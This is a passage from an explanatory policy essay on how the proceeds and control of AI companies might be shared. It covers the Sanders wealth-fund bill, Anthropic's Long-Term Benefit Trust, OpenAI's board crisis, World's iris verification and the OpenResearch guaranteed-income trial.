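The public's percentage also depends on whether the company later issues more shares. Suppose the company with 200 shares issues 20 more to its staff. The fund's stake would fall to about 45 percent, but the bill would require that the fund receive another 20 shares, restoring its stake to half. The reported terms of OpenAI's offer include no such protection against dilution.

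### What each plan would pay

*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a press release from the senator's office, promises a first payment of more than $1,000 a person. The calculation takes three steps, shown here for a population of 340 million:

1. Start with the value of the stake: $42.6 billion for OpenAI's gift, or $7 trillion for the Sanders fund.
2. Take 5 percent of it, which gives $2.13 billion or $350 billion a year.
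3. Divide by 340 million people, which gives about $6 or about $1,030 each.

The Sanders fund would pay over 160 times as much. Its larger percentage accounts for a factor of ten, and the rest comes from including more companies. A $7 trillion fund that owns half of each company implies a combined value of $14 trillion, more than 16 times OpenAI's valuation. The middle row below therefore shows a 5 percent gift from all the companies.

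| Plan | Value of the stake | Yearly payout at 5 percent | Per resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent of OpenAI | $42.6 billion | $2.13 billion | $6 |
| 5 percent of every company the bill covers | $700 billion | $35 billion | $103 |
| 50 percent of every company the bill covers | $7 trillion | $350 billion | $1,029 |

These figures assume that the fund can turn 5 percent of its value into cash each year, which would be difficult. The bill would prohibit payouts that require the fund to sell shares. Sanders told reporters that the money would come from dividends, but admitted that many AI companies are not yet profitable. A company can't pay a dividend to the fund alone, because every share of the same class receives the same amount. To send the fund $350 billion, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion in total.

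Anthropic plans to pay no dividends. If the companies paid out 1 percent of their market value a year, the fund could give each resident about $206. Likewise, a fund that held only OpenAI's gift of shares would have to sell some to pay each resident even $6, unless OpenAI started paying dividends.

### What lasted in Alaska and Norway

OpenAI and Sanders both point to Alaska, which has paid its residents a yearly dividend since 1982 from a fund built on oil revenue. Alaskans created the fund in 1976 through a constitutional amendment that requires at least a quarter of the state's oil and mineral royalties to go into it. The principal, the money paid in, can go only into investments that produce income, and legislators can't spend it without another public vote. By the end of May 2026, the fund held more than $91.2 billion.

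The dividend itself has no such protection, because only an ordinary law sets its formula. In 2016, after oil revenue collapsed, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for that year's dividend, cutting each payment from roughly $2,050 to $1,022. A state senator and two former legislators sued and lost in 2017, when the Alaska Supreme Court held that legislators must approve the dividend every year, like other spending. Since then, politicians have in practice chosen the amount. According to the findings in the Sanders bill, it was $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023 and $1,000 in 2025.

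Norway's oil fund, which Sanders values at more than $2 trillion, pays into the government's budget and sends nothing directly to individuals. Since 2001, governments have followed a guideline that limits what they spend, over time, to the fund's expected return after inflation. They first estimated that return at 4 percent a year and lowered the estimate to 3 percent in 2017. Parliament can ignore the guideline, and governments spent more during the financial crisis and the pandemic. The guideline has survived because the main parties support it and because it lets governments spend more in bad years if they spend less in good ones.

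In both places, the capital has lasted better than any particular payment. The Sanders bill would protect the capital less well than Alaska does, because a later Congress could repeal it by an ordinary vote. Its payments would also have the same weakness as Alaska's dividend, because the bill only authorizes Congress to spend 5 percent of the fund each year. Congress would still have to vote for the money and decide how much of it to pay in cash, so the $1,000 would not meet the condition of entitlement.

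Payments from the Sanders fund would also be less steady. Alaska now limits yearly withdrawals to about 5 percent of its fund's average value over five years, while the bill uses an average over a single year. If AI shares fell by half and stayed there, the payment would fall by half soon afterwards. Alaska and Norway also spread their oil money across a wide range of investments, and Norway's fund may not own more than 10 percent of the votes in any one company. The Sanders fund would own half of every company in one industry. Sanders's office writes that the companies would bear the losses if their value fell. The Treasury would not have to cover those losses, but the fund would bear half of them. The fund proposed in OpenAI's April paper is better on this point because it would hold a broader range of companies.

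### The government as owner and regulator

A government that owns part of an AI company has a financial reason to help it grow. OpenAI's proposal became public while the White House was deciding when the company could release its most powerful models widely. If the government owned 5 percent of OpenAI, delaying a release could reduce the value of the public's shares. Investors told Axios that the offer looked like a public relations stunt or a way to win the administration's favour.

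The conflict already exists in a milder form. The federal government takes 21 percent of American companies' taxable profits, so it benefits when they do well even if it owns no shares. A 5 percent stake without votes would add little to the conflict, but a 50 percent stake would add a great deal, especially once voters came to expect the payments.

The bill includes provisions meant to limit political influence. Commissioners could not own shares in AI companies or take jobs with them for five years after leaving. They would have to publish their votes every quarter, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or misconduct. But the Supreme Court has weakened similar limits on removal at other agencies in recent years.

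The American Action Forum worries that suppliers would compete for the best relationship with the White House instead of offering the best product. It also points out that one commission would choose directors for companies that are supposed to compete. The bill forbids the commission to coordinate competitors, but that ban would be hard to enforce when all the commission's representatives must pursue the same goals. Non-voting shares would avoid much of this problem, but they would give the public no say in the companies' decisions.

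### Property and investment

The Congressional Research Service warned that companies or their shareholders could challenge a compulsory transfer in court. The US Constitution does not let the government take private property for public use without fair compensation. The bill calls the transfer an excise tax, and Congress has wide powers to tax, but judges would have to decide whether that label fits a law that takes half of a company and half of its votes.

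Sanders, in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, replies that AI companies took the public's property first, by training their models on books, songs, journalism and code without permission or payment. This is a good argument for making them pay something, but it does not explain why the public's share should be half. It also applies much better to companies that train models than to those that make chips or run data centres. Some of the cost would fall on pension funds and small investors who had no part in those decisions.

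In principle, a one-time tax on existing wealth need not discourage later investment, because nobody can avoid it by investing less. But investors may reasonably doubt that a government will take half their shares only once. A start-up with $190 million in sales would also have good reason to stop growing or sell itself to a larger company before it reached $200 million.

The rule that protects the public's percentage would do more damage. Suppose a company is worth $200 and the fund owns half of it. The company needs $20 for a new data centre and raises the money by selling shares. The fund must receive a new share for each one the investors buy, so it gets half of the data centre's value without paying for any of it. If the data centre is worth $30, the company is worth $230 and the private half is worth $115. The new investors need $20 of that to get their money back, which leaves the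 original private owners with $95 instead of $100. They gain only if the data centre is worth more than $40, twice what it cost.

Companies could avoid this penalty by borrowing or by reinvesting their profits, but young companies often can't do either on a large scale. A simple amendment would let the fund's percentage fall when a company sells shares to outsiders for cash at a fair price, and require the company to issue new shares to the fund only when it gives shares away, for example to its staff.

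### People outside the United States

The findings in the Sanders bill attribute AI's value to "humanity's collective intelligence", but the bill would pay only Americans, and OpenAI's proposed gift has the same limit. A translator in Kenya whose writing helped train a model, and who then lost work to it, would get nothing from either.

Either plan could also take money from the OpenAI Foundation, a charity meant to serve everyone. The Foundation owned about 22 percent of OpenAI after the March fundraising, a stake worth roughly $190 billion. By doubling the number of shares, the bill would move about $95 billion of that to the American fund. Even a 5 percent gift in new shares would cost the Foundation about $9 billion.

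Defenders can reply that Congress answers to American voters and that other governments can tax AI companies' sales or buy their shares, as Norway's fund does. That works for rich countries, but most poor ones have little to invest and few AI companies to tax. If the $350 billion were instead divided among the world's 8.2 billion people, each would receive about $43 a year, which is a small sum for most Americans but would matter to a family living on $2 a day.

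## Telling a share of the proceeds from a share of control

A public stake without votes would pay citizens but leave all decisions about AI with the people who now make them. Companies often call any kind of wider sharing "democratizing" AI, and the word has at least four meanings.

*Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) treats sharing the proceeds of AI and sharing control of it as two of four kinds of democratization. Democratizing use lets more people use AI products. Democratizing development lets more people help build them, for example by downloading a model and changing it. Democratizing profits shares the money AI makes more widely, and democratizing governance gives the people affected a say in how anyone uses, builds or shares AI.

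These aims can conflict. A tool for discovering drugs can also be used to design poisons, and few people besides pharmaceutical researchers would benefit from using it. If the public had a say, it might restrict the tool to a few laboratories and share the medicines widely, so better governance would mean fewer people using the tool. Seger and colleagues conclude that governance takes precedence, because the value of the other three aims depends on what the people affected want. That goes a little far for money, since cash helps a poor family whether or not anyone voted on it.

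The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, has made a similar distinction for sharing between countries. Its paper *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) distinguishes between sharing financial proceeds, sharing access to AI systems, and sharing the resources needed to build them, such as computing power.

Suppose an AI company wants to help Ghana. It could pay the government a share of its revenue or let Ghanaian hospitals use its best model for free. The government could spend the money on anything, including a rival's model. Free access would be worth more if the company did not otherwise sell the model there, but the hospitals would come to depend on a supplier that could start charging or cut them off. Neither offer would give Ghanaians any say over what the next model can do or when the company releases it.

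### A procedure for reading any arrangement

A reader can find out what a company is sharing by identifying who makes its decisions, checking whether anyone can overrule them, and then tracing where its money goes.

1. **Who appoints and removes the directors?** Look in the corporate charter for shares with special votes. Count the seats that people actually occupy, and find out who breaks a tie.
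2. **Who can halt a release?** Look for a named person or committee with the power to refuse, and for anyone who can override the refusal. A right to advance notice is not a power to refuse.
3. **Who can change the rules?** Find the amendment clause and the majority it requires. If others can take away a body's powers without its consent, the body may hesitate to use them.
4. **Who receives the money?** Check whether the recipients also hold any of the first three powers.

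### How Anthropic's Trust works

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has some control over the company but no share of its proceeds. It holds a single share of a special class, Class T, which pays nothing and exists mainly to elect and remove directors. The Trust has places for five trustees, who hold no equity in the company, according to Anthropic (2026). They serve one-year terms and choose their own successors after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. The Trust is legally a purpose trust, so the trustees serve a stated aim instead of particular beneficiaries, and no member of the public can go to court as a beneficiary.

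Anthropic designed the Trust's power to grow. The trustees could at first elect one of five directors, then two and finally three, as time passed or the company raised more money. In 2023, Anthropic promised that they would elect a majority of the board within four years. It reasoned that a young company works best with few people to satisfy, and needs more checks as its effects on society increase. The trustees can also request company information, but Anthropic may withhold some of it, such as customers' confidential data, according to the lawyers who designed the Trust, writing on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance.

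Under what Anthropic called a failsafe, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the Trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority would rise as the Trust gained seats. Anthropic defended this by saying that the Trust was an experiment and that people rarely get such a structure right on the first try.

Critics replied that the Trust might be powerless. Anthropic had published neither the trust agreement nor the size of the supermajority, so outsiders could not tell how easily a few large investors could abolish the Trust. Trustees who knew this could happen might never risk a decision that investors disliked. A paper described by Fortune (2026) in June judged Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's, but made the same point about the supermajority.

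The Trust was also slow to use the power it had. Its appointees became a majority of the board on April 14, 2026, according to Kingston, a business ethics professor. One of them resigned in May, ending the majority after about a month. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous analyst loops (2026), notes that the Trust had not filled the seat by October 7. That left three directors from the Trust and three others, with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, able to break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest.

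### What the listing documents changed

In October 2026, Anthropic published the trust agreement with its listing papers. The agreement would be hard for outside stockholders to enforce. To sue under it, they must have held at least 10 percent of the eligible votes for a year and must keep them until the case ends, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026). At a company worth about $1.5 trillion, many of whose shares carry no votes, that probably means stock worth around $100 billion. By contrast, an investor needs only $2 million of stock to sue the directors for neglecting the company's public purpose. The trustees, the company and the founders' entity can also enforce the agreement, but outsiders would be most likely to complain about those same parties.

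The founders gained the most. Amodei owns only about 2 percent of the company, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*, but the founders' special share now decides the election of every director whom the Trust does not choose. If most of the founders can't agree, the share's votes follow those of the public shareholders. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the share disappears once the entity that holds it has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The board would then divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, which would make a takeover slower.

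Employees other than the founders receive a class of shares that carries votes only on limited matters. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. If so, the main threat to the trustees now comes from insiders instead of investors. That should reassure people who worry about pressure for quick profits, but not those who worry that the founders themselves will misjudge a danger.

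The Trust's majority is also less secure than it looks. Sharma notes that filling one of its seats requires additional approval, so the trustees can be sure of filling only three of the seven seats on their own.

The trustees usually can't stop a release either. Under Anthropic's safety policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company has assessed a model's risks well enough to proceed. The company needs approval from both the board and the Trust only when the case for proceeding relies heavily on the argument that other companies' AI makes the risk unavoidable. In other cases the trustees can give advice or replace directors, which is a slow way to delay a product. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the listing papers give the Trust no authority over daily management or strategy.

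Neil Buddy Shah was the only one of the five original trustees still serving at the time of the filing. The other trustees were former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, physicist Christopher Stubbs and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. The documents support that view, because they give the Trust real influence over who sits on the board but much less over what the company builds.

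### Four arrangements compared

The table applies the four questions to the two existing bodies and to two kinds of public fund. The voting stake is modeled on the Sanders bill, which would give a federal fund half of each large AI company.

| | OpenAI Foundation | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Non-voting dividend fund | Voting public stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints directors? | The Foundation | The Trust elects a majority, and the founders' share normally decides the rest | The company's voting shareholders | The fund's commissioners and the private shareholders, according to their votes |
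| Who can halt a release? | The Foundation's safety committee, or the company | Company executives and the board, with the Trust's approval needed in one case | The company | The company, whose board would include the fund's directors |
| Who can change the rules? | The Foundation and the company, within limits set by two attorneys general | The trustees together with stockholders, or founders and employees without them | The legislature, or the company if the fund is voluntary | Congress |
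| Who receives the money? | The Foundation, which chooses whom to support | Nobody, because the Trust's share pays nothing | Citizens | Citizens, as cash or public services |

The OpenAI Foundation is the only one of the four that combines a large share of the proceeds with the power to halt a release. But the public elects nobody at either the Foundation or the Trust. Voters would have some influence over the public stake only through the politicians who choose its commissioners. With half of the votes, the fund could block a resolution but not pass one alone. A shareholder with 5 percent of the votes could do neither without other shareholders' support.

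### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board used its strongest power and dismissed Altman. It announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. Four of the six directors supported the decision, and they needed no one else's permission. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to the company but had no seat on the board.

The decision lasted five days. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, to Greg Brockman, who had resigned in protest, and to any colleagues who wanted to follow. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. One of them was Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted for the dismissal. Many employees also had money at stake because they were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion. Altman returned, and three of the four directors who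 had dismissed him left the board.

A law firm that reviewed these events concluded that the directors had acted within their authority, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. The directors legally controlled OpenAI's name, software and contracts, but not its staff, who could resign, or Microsoft's computers. Without the staff and computers, the company would have lost most of its value.

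The directors gave the staff few reasons and went through two interim chief executives in three days. They would have had a better chance of prevailing with a clear account of a serious danger, a successor ready and some support among senior researchers. But a board that has to win over the staff before it can overrule management is a weaker safeguard than its legal powers suggest.

Anthropic's directors could face similar resistance. The company's employees own stock, and about half have pledged some of it to charity, so a fall in the share price would hurt both them and the causes they support. Investors without votes also have influence. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, according to Rijo, so a long delay to an important model could lose the company some of that funding as well as sales.

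### Why payments might not last without control

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) that people could not count on a share of the money from AI, though many might accept that money in place of a say over the technology. Governments and companies now have selfish reasons to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content because they need people's work and taxes. More than four fifths of US federal revenue comes from personal income and payroll taxes, and most of that is tax on wages. If AI did the work instead, the revenue would come from a few companies, and the government would have more reason to please those companies than to please its citizens. Citizens could no longer strike, and they would be asking for money from people who needed nothing from them.

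Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Gradual Disempowerment*, without assuming that anyone seizes power or wishes people harm. They argue that economies, governments and cultures have served human interests partly because they could not run without people. Companies and officials could replace people with AI one task at a time, with a sensible reason each time. Elections might continue, but AI companies' wealth would shape the laws in ways that helped the companies grow. Each change would make the next one harder to resist.

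Philip Pettit would object to this dependence even if the money always arrived. Drago and Laine predict that the money will eventually stop, so evidence can count for or against their argument.

Public pensions are one piece of evidence against the simple claim that people receive payments only while they are economically useful. Most retired people no longer work, yet they receive large pensions that politicians are afraid to cut. They also vote in large numbers, and younger workers expect to need the same pensions one day. This suggests that payments can outlast people's economic usefulness if the recipients keep political power, but it gives no reason to expect payments to last for people who have lost both.

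### The evidence from oil states

States that rely on oil revenue are the closest comparison, because their governments can fund themselves without taxing most citizens. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after he allowed for income and other differences. He suggested that their governments used the money to keep taxes low, reward supporters and pay for security forces.

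Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Comparing countries with one another can mislead, because a country may have been undemocratic long before anyone found oil there. Haber and Menaldo instead followed individual countries over time, in some cases from 1800, and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make a country more authoritarian.

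Jørgen Andersen and Ross reexamined these data in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) and found that oil became an obstacle to democracy only after the 1970s, when governments in many developing countries took control of revenue that had previously gone to foreign companies. Their finding helps explain the disagreement but does not settle it. It also suggests that the source of the wealth matters less than whether rulers can collect it without the public's cooperation.

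Norway was a stable democracy with an effective tax system before it found oil, and it has remained one. Countries that already have strong courts, parties and parliaments may cope with AI wealth as Norway did with oil. But most Norwegians continued to work and pay taxes, while Drago and Laine worry about a world in which most people do neither.

Their argument explains the Gulf monarchies less well, because these governments have paid for their citizens' housing, fuel and public jobs for decades while giving them little control. In 2011, as protests spread through the Arab world, Saudi Arabia announced benefits worth about $130 billion. It cut public employees' allowances in 2016 after oil prices fell, then restored them the next year amid public discontent. People without a meaningful vote evidently had some bargaining power, probably because their rulers feared unrest. But that power depends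 on human soldiers and police who might refuse orders, and AI could eventually replace many of them too. These benefits also go mainly to citizens, while millions of foreign workers receive far less.

### The case for money without votes

Spreading control widely also has drawbacks. Seger and colleagues acknowledge that large public consultations are slow and expensive, and that participants are usually self-selected. A lobby, or the AI companies' own employees, could fill the meetings. Ordinary legislation has a stronger claim to represent everyone, but political disputes can stall it, and it applies only within national borders.

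Wider control could also make AI less safe. Voters who enjoyed their dividend might oppose delaying a profitable model, just as shareholders might. If each of several bodies had to approve an urgent security measure, an attack could succeed before they agreed. Some ways of spreading control also cannot be reversed. In 2023, Meta gave selected researchers the files needed to run its LLaMA model, and within a week someone had leaked them to the public.

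Many people may prefer money to control. Investors bought Anthropic's shares when it listed in November, even though its October filing had warned that holders of its public shares would generally be unable to affect the outcome of any vote. Concentrated control has not generally made such investments worse. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter on American technology companies that listed after 1980. Those with more than one class of stock beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Part of the gap may come from selection, since founders of the most promising companies can demand extra votes and still find buyers.

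However, an investor's choice is a poor guide to what citizens would accept. A shareholder who dislikes the founders' decisions can quickly sell the stock, but someone whose employer, hospital and government all use the same company's models can't easily escape its decisions, and has more reason to want a say in them. A small payment would be a poor exchange for that say, though a family struggling to buy food might reasonably take it.

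A company can share control without holding a referendum on every model. Seger and colleagues favour panels of ordinary people, chosen by lot to reflect the wider population, who hear from experts before making recommendations. Meta has tried such panels in several countries. A panel could decide which uses of AI need special permission, or how much risk is acceptable in exchange for faster medical progress, and leave emergencies to the company's staff. For a panel to have control and not only advise, the company's charter would have to oblige the directors to follow its decisions, or at least to explain any refusal to do so to an independent body that could overrule them.

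## Checking how payments would reach people

Money is easier to share than control, but a payment to everyone on Earth still has to arrive. It needs at least four things:

- A list on which every person appears exactly once. Anyone missing from it goes unpaid, and anyone who can register ten times collects ten payments.
- A cheap payment channel that reaches people without bank accounts. If each person were due $30 a year, as in the earlier example of an equally divided windfall, a fee of $1 a month would take $12 of it.
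- Money from a source that will last as long as the payments are supposed to.
- Someone answerable for errors, who can restore a missing payment and whom an ordinary recipient can actually reach.

Elon Musk's promise of one SpaceX share for every American child has no list of recipients yet. Musk did not explain whether "kid" meant everyone under 18, or whether children who are not citizens would count (Berkowitz, 2026, *Musk pledges 1 SpaceX share for every child in America*). In July, SpaceX's chief operating officer, Gwynne Shotwell, made a smaller pledge of a share to each of 2 million Trump Accounts. Her pledge avoids the problem because the government programme supplies both the list of recipients and a way to deliver the shares.

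Poor countries often lack such a system. The World Bank estimates that roughly 800 million people have no official proof of identity, and many of them would have the most to gain from a global dividend.

### How World checks that someone is new

World, known as Worldcoin until 2024, is the most ambitious private attempt to build such a list. Sam Altman and Alex Blania cofounded the company that develops it, Tools for Humanity, while a foundation registered in the Cayman Islands oversees the network. Signing up works like this:

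1. A person installs World's app and visits an Orb, a metal sphere with cameras inside.
2. The Orb checks that it is looking at a living person and photographs both irises, the coloured rings around the pupils.
3. Software turns the texture of each iris into an iris code, a long string of ones and zeros.
4. The system compares the new code with all the earlier ones. Two photographs of the same eye never match perfectly, so it measures what fraction of the digits differ and treats a small difference as the same person.
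5. If the code matches nobody's, the person gets a World ID on their phone. They can use it to prove to a website that they are a verified human without revealing which one.
6. Where regulators allow it, the person can then claim some of World's cryptocurrency, WLD.

The company says the Orb does not keep the photographs, and that separate organizations hold encrypted pieces of each code.

The comparison in step 4 gets harder as the list grows, because each new person has to be distinguished from everyone already on it. If the chance of wrongly matching any two people is *f*, then enrolling *N* people wrongly turns away about *f* × *N*² ÷ 2 people. If *f* were one in a trillion, World would have turned away about 160 people while enrolling 18 million, and would turn away about 34 million while enrolling all 8.2 billion people on Earth. Everyone wrongly turned away would need another way to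 prove that they had never signed up.

A payout system also needs more than proof that each recipient is unique. An iris code does not show whether its owner has died, and an enrolled person can sell their phone and password to someone else, who then collects the money.

By late July 2026, Orbs had verified more than 18 million people, or about 0.2 percent of the world's population, according to Eightco (2026), a listed company that owns a large amount of WLD. About 21 million more had joined the network without a scan. In 2021 the project predicted a billion users by 2023, according to Protos' *Over half of World ID holders haven’t scanned their eyeballs*. World had verified 12.35 million people by April 2025 and has since added about 4.5 million a year. At that rate, verifying everyone would take about 1,800 years.

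Biometric enrolment can go much faster. India's government signed up a billion people for its Aadhaar identity system in under six years. But Aadhaar had the authority of a state, and some poor families lost food rations when the system failed to recognize their fingerprints.

### What a WLD token is worth

World will create 10 billion tokens in its first 15 years. The table uses the token split announced at the July 2023 launch, as reported in CoinDesk's *Worldcoin Releases Tokenomics, Report Geofenced for Some Countries* (2023), and a price of $0.36 per token, which Eightco gave for late July 2026.

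| Intended holders | Tokens | Value at $0.36 |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 6 billion | $2.16 billion |
| Other community purposes | 1.5 billion | $540 million |
| Investors in Tools for Humanity | 1.35 billion | $486 million |
| Initial development team | 980 million | $353 million |
| Reserve | 170 million | $61 million |

The last three rows add up to 25 percent. World originally planned 20 percent for insiders but raised the share because the project proved more complex and costly than expected.

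The grant per person has varied by country and date. Kenyans who signed up in 2023 typically got 25 tokens, then worth about $50. Those tokens would have been worth about $9 in July 2026. The token traded at around $2.76 on its first day, according to Fortune (2023), and has since fallen 87 percent.

If World enrolled everyone, each person's share of the 6 billion tokens meant for users would be less than one token, or about 26 cents. Eightco alone held 302 million tokens in July, enough to give 12 million people 25 each.

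WLD also differs from a share in an AI company because it gives holders no claim on any such company's profits, including OpenAI's. The token is worth only what the next buyer will pay for it. Good news about OpenAI might attract buyers and raise the price, but it wouldn't oblige OpenAI to pay holders anything.

A basic income through World would therefore need money from somewhere else, such as a share of an AI laboratory's profits, as Finxter's *Worldcoin* points out. No laboratory has promised such money. The closest provision in World's own rules is an option to create up to 1.5 percent more tokens a year after the first 15 years. With 10 billion tokens at $0.36 each, that would be at most $54 million a year, or $3 for each person verified so far. Existing holders would bear the cost because the new tokens would dilute the value of theirs.

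World has lately put more effort into selling identity checks. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) describes projects with the dating app Tinder and the software company Okta. In October, World launched a product for banks but did not name any bank using it, according to Abrams' *World launches World ID suite for banks* (2026). Fees from such customers could one day pay for a dividend, but only if World chose to spend them that way.

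### Paying people to be scanned

More than 350,000 Kenyans signed up for Worldcoin within a week of its 2023 launch there, according to CIPIT's *Kenya High Court’s Worldcoin Determination*. Five civil society groups went to court, and in *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others* (2025), High Court of Kenya judge Roselyne Aburili found that the companies behind Worldcoin had broken data protection law and violated the constitutional right to privacy. They had begun scanning people's irises without the required registrations or a proper risk assessment, and had continued after the data regulator told them to stop. Local agents sometimes installed the app and accepted its terms on people's behalf.

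The companies replied that they had submitted a risk assessment and that the groups had no right to sue, since nobody had scanned the groups themselves. Aburili rejected both arguments. Kenya's constitution lets anyone sue in the public interest over a violated right, a far broader rule than the American ones on who can enforce a charitable promise.

She gave the companies seven days to destroy the data and barred them from collecting more without a proper assessment or by offering tokens for consent. Kenya's data regulator later said the company had erased all of it, RegTech Africa reports. Erasing the data protects these people, but it also takes them off the list, so World can no longer tell whether they have enrolled before.

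In January 2025, Brazil's data protection authority acted more directly against the payment, ordering Tools for Humanity to stop giving Brazilians anything of value for an iris scan. The company proposed training its staff not to discuss the tokens and moving the tokens to a separate app, which would release them gradually as people used the service. It also wanted to rely on fraud prevention instead of consent as its legal ground for using the data. Miola (2025), in *VOTO Nº 11/2025/DIR-IM/CD*, rejected both proposals on the authority's behalf, because people would still be paid for their irises and the company had not justified changing its legal ground in the middle of an investigation. The authority added a daily fine for any breach.

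The company then offered rewards for recruiting others who completed a scan. The authority also rejected this in August 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Board of Directors of the National Data Protection Authority upheld order*. In the March decision, Miola stressed that the ban was preliminary and that the authority might still find that people had validly consented. Tools for Humanity says it complies with the law, according to A Gazeta do Amapá.

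Other regulators have objected to the scanning itself. Spain's regulator ordered a temporary halt in March 2024 after complaints that World had scanned minors and given people no way to withdraw consent. The company accused the regulator of bypassing European procedures, but a Spanish court left the order in place. In May, Hong Kong's privacy commissioner told World to stop its scans there, which had covered 8,302 people. The commissioner considered the images excessive because staff beside the Orb could see whether someone was human. But staff can't see whether that person has already signed up in another city, which weakens the objection.

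It is harder to say whether a small payment makes consent less free. Aburili wrote of "luring desperate and poor Kenyans with cryptocurrency tokens". Fifty dollars is a lot of money to someone who earns a few dollars a day, and a person who regrets the bargain can't change their iris the way they could change a password. But poor people often accept unpleasant jobs for money, and a regulator who forbids the payment leaves them with less. Honest information and an easy way to delete the data would answer much of the complaint about a single small grant.

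They would not be enough for a basic income. Suppose the payment grew to $500 a month and a scan were the only way to get it. Few poor people could afford to refuse, so their consent would mean less as the payment became more useful. Accepting other proof, such as a passport or the word of several neighbours who have already enrolled, would solve this by letting people refuse the scan without losing the money.

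### A thousand dollars a month for three years

Altman has also backed a large trial of what happens when people receive cash. The University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study* reports that the project grew out of his belief that some form of basic income may become necessary as AI replaces workers. OpenResearch, a nonprofit laboratory he helped fund, organized the trial with academic economists.

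*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024, revised January 2026) reports how monthly payments affected work and spending among 3,000 low-income people aged 21 to 40 in Texas and Illinois. From November 2020 to October 2023, a randomly chosen third received $1,000 a month and the rest received $50. The average household had earned about $29,900 in 2019, so the larger payment raised its income by about 40 percent.

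Even in the United States, delivering the money took work. The organizers opened online bank accounts for 348 participants who had none. They excluded people on certain disability benefits or in subsidized housing, who might have lost that help because of the extra income. Illinois passed a law letting participants keep food assistance and other benefits, while Texas protected fewer benefits.

The table compares people who received $1,000 with those who received $50. The ranges extend about two standard errors either way.

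| Outcome | Estimated difference | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Share of participants in work | 4.1 points lower | 0.8 to 7.4 points lower |
| Participant's hours of work per week | 1.3 lower | 0.1 to 2.5 lower |
| Household's hours of work per week | 2.4 lower | 0.6 to 4.2 lower |
| Participant's yearly wages | $1,600 lower | $3,400 lower to $200 higher |

The estimated fall in employment is 2.3 percentage points using surveys alone and 6.6 using employers' reports to the state. Vivalt and colleagues prefer the figure that combines the two. They also estimate that for every extra dollar a household received, its other income fell by about 28 cents, leaving it about 72 cents better off.

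People used most of the time they gained for leisure. They did not find better jobs. More of them became interested in starting a business, but there was no clear increase in the number who started one. They spent the extra money mostly on everyday goods and services. Participants reported additional spending equal to only about 30 percent of the transfer, but they saved very little, so they probably forgot or left out much of what they spent.

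Stress, mental health and food security improved in the first year, but the gains then faded. Physical health did not improve significantly, according to Outlook India. Participants were 4.2 points more likely to report a disability, perhaps because they could afford to see a doctor who diagnosed one, but that difference was no longer significant by the final survey. In a later paper on families, OpenResearch found that parents who received the larger payment spent more on their children and reported supervising them more closely. This is encouraging, though parents may describe their own behaviour too favourably.

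The trial is good evidence against the fear that poor people who receive cash will mostly stop working, but weaker evidence about the effects of a permanent AI dividend. Participants knew the money would end after three years, which gave them a good reason to keep a job, and they looked for work more actively in the final year. Someone with a payment for life might work less, or might risk going back to university. Alaska's permanent dividend is a better guide on this point. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that it did not reduce overall employment in the state, although it has often been below $2,000 a year.

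Paying a thousand people scattered across two states also can't push up rents or wages, whereas paying everyone might. The recipients got the cash while jobs were plentiful and pay for low-wage workers was rising quickly. If AI had removed those jobs, a small drop in hours worked would hardly matter, and the important question would be whether someone could live on $12,000 a year.

The trial could not test funding either. Its monthly payments cost about $40 million over three years. Paying $1,000 a month to all 340 million Americans would cost about $4.1 trillion a year, nearly 12 times what the Sanders fund is meant to pay out.

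### Computing capacity and "universal high income"

Altman has since become less enthusiastic about cash payments. In a May 2026 interview with The Atlantic, he said that fixed payments alone would not be enough, according to Knight (2026) in *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*. He would rather give people "an ownership share in whatever the AI creates" (quoted in Rajan, 2026, *On UBI, UBW, and UEW*), through either public wealth funds or what he calls universal basic compute.

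Universal basic compute would give everyone a slice of the computing capacity that runs advanced AI. Altman says people could use their slice, sell it or donate it, for example to cancer research. The idea has some appeal because it would give people a little influence over what AI works on. But most people who need rent money would sell, and the main buyers would be AI companies, which could bargain hard with millions of small sellers. A slice would also lose value whenever computing became cheaper.

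The amounts could also be tiny. If a company that spent $100 billion a year on computing gave a tenth of that computing to everyone in the world, each person's portion would cost about $1.20 a year to provide. No AI company has set aside any capacity for this, and nobody has built a system for allocating or trading the portions.

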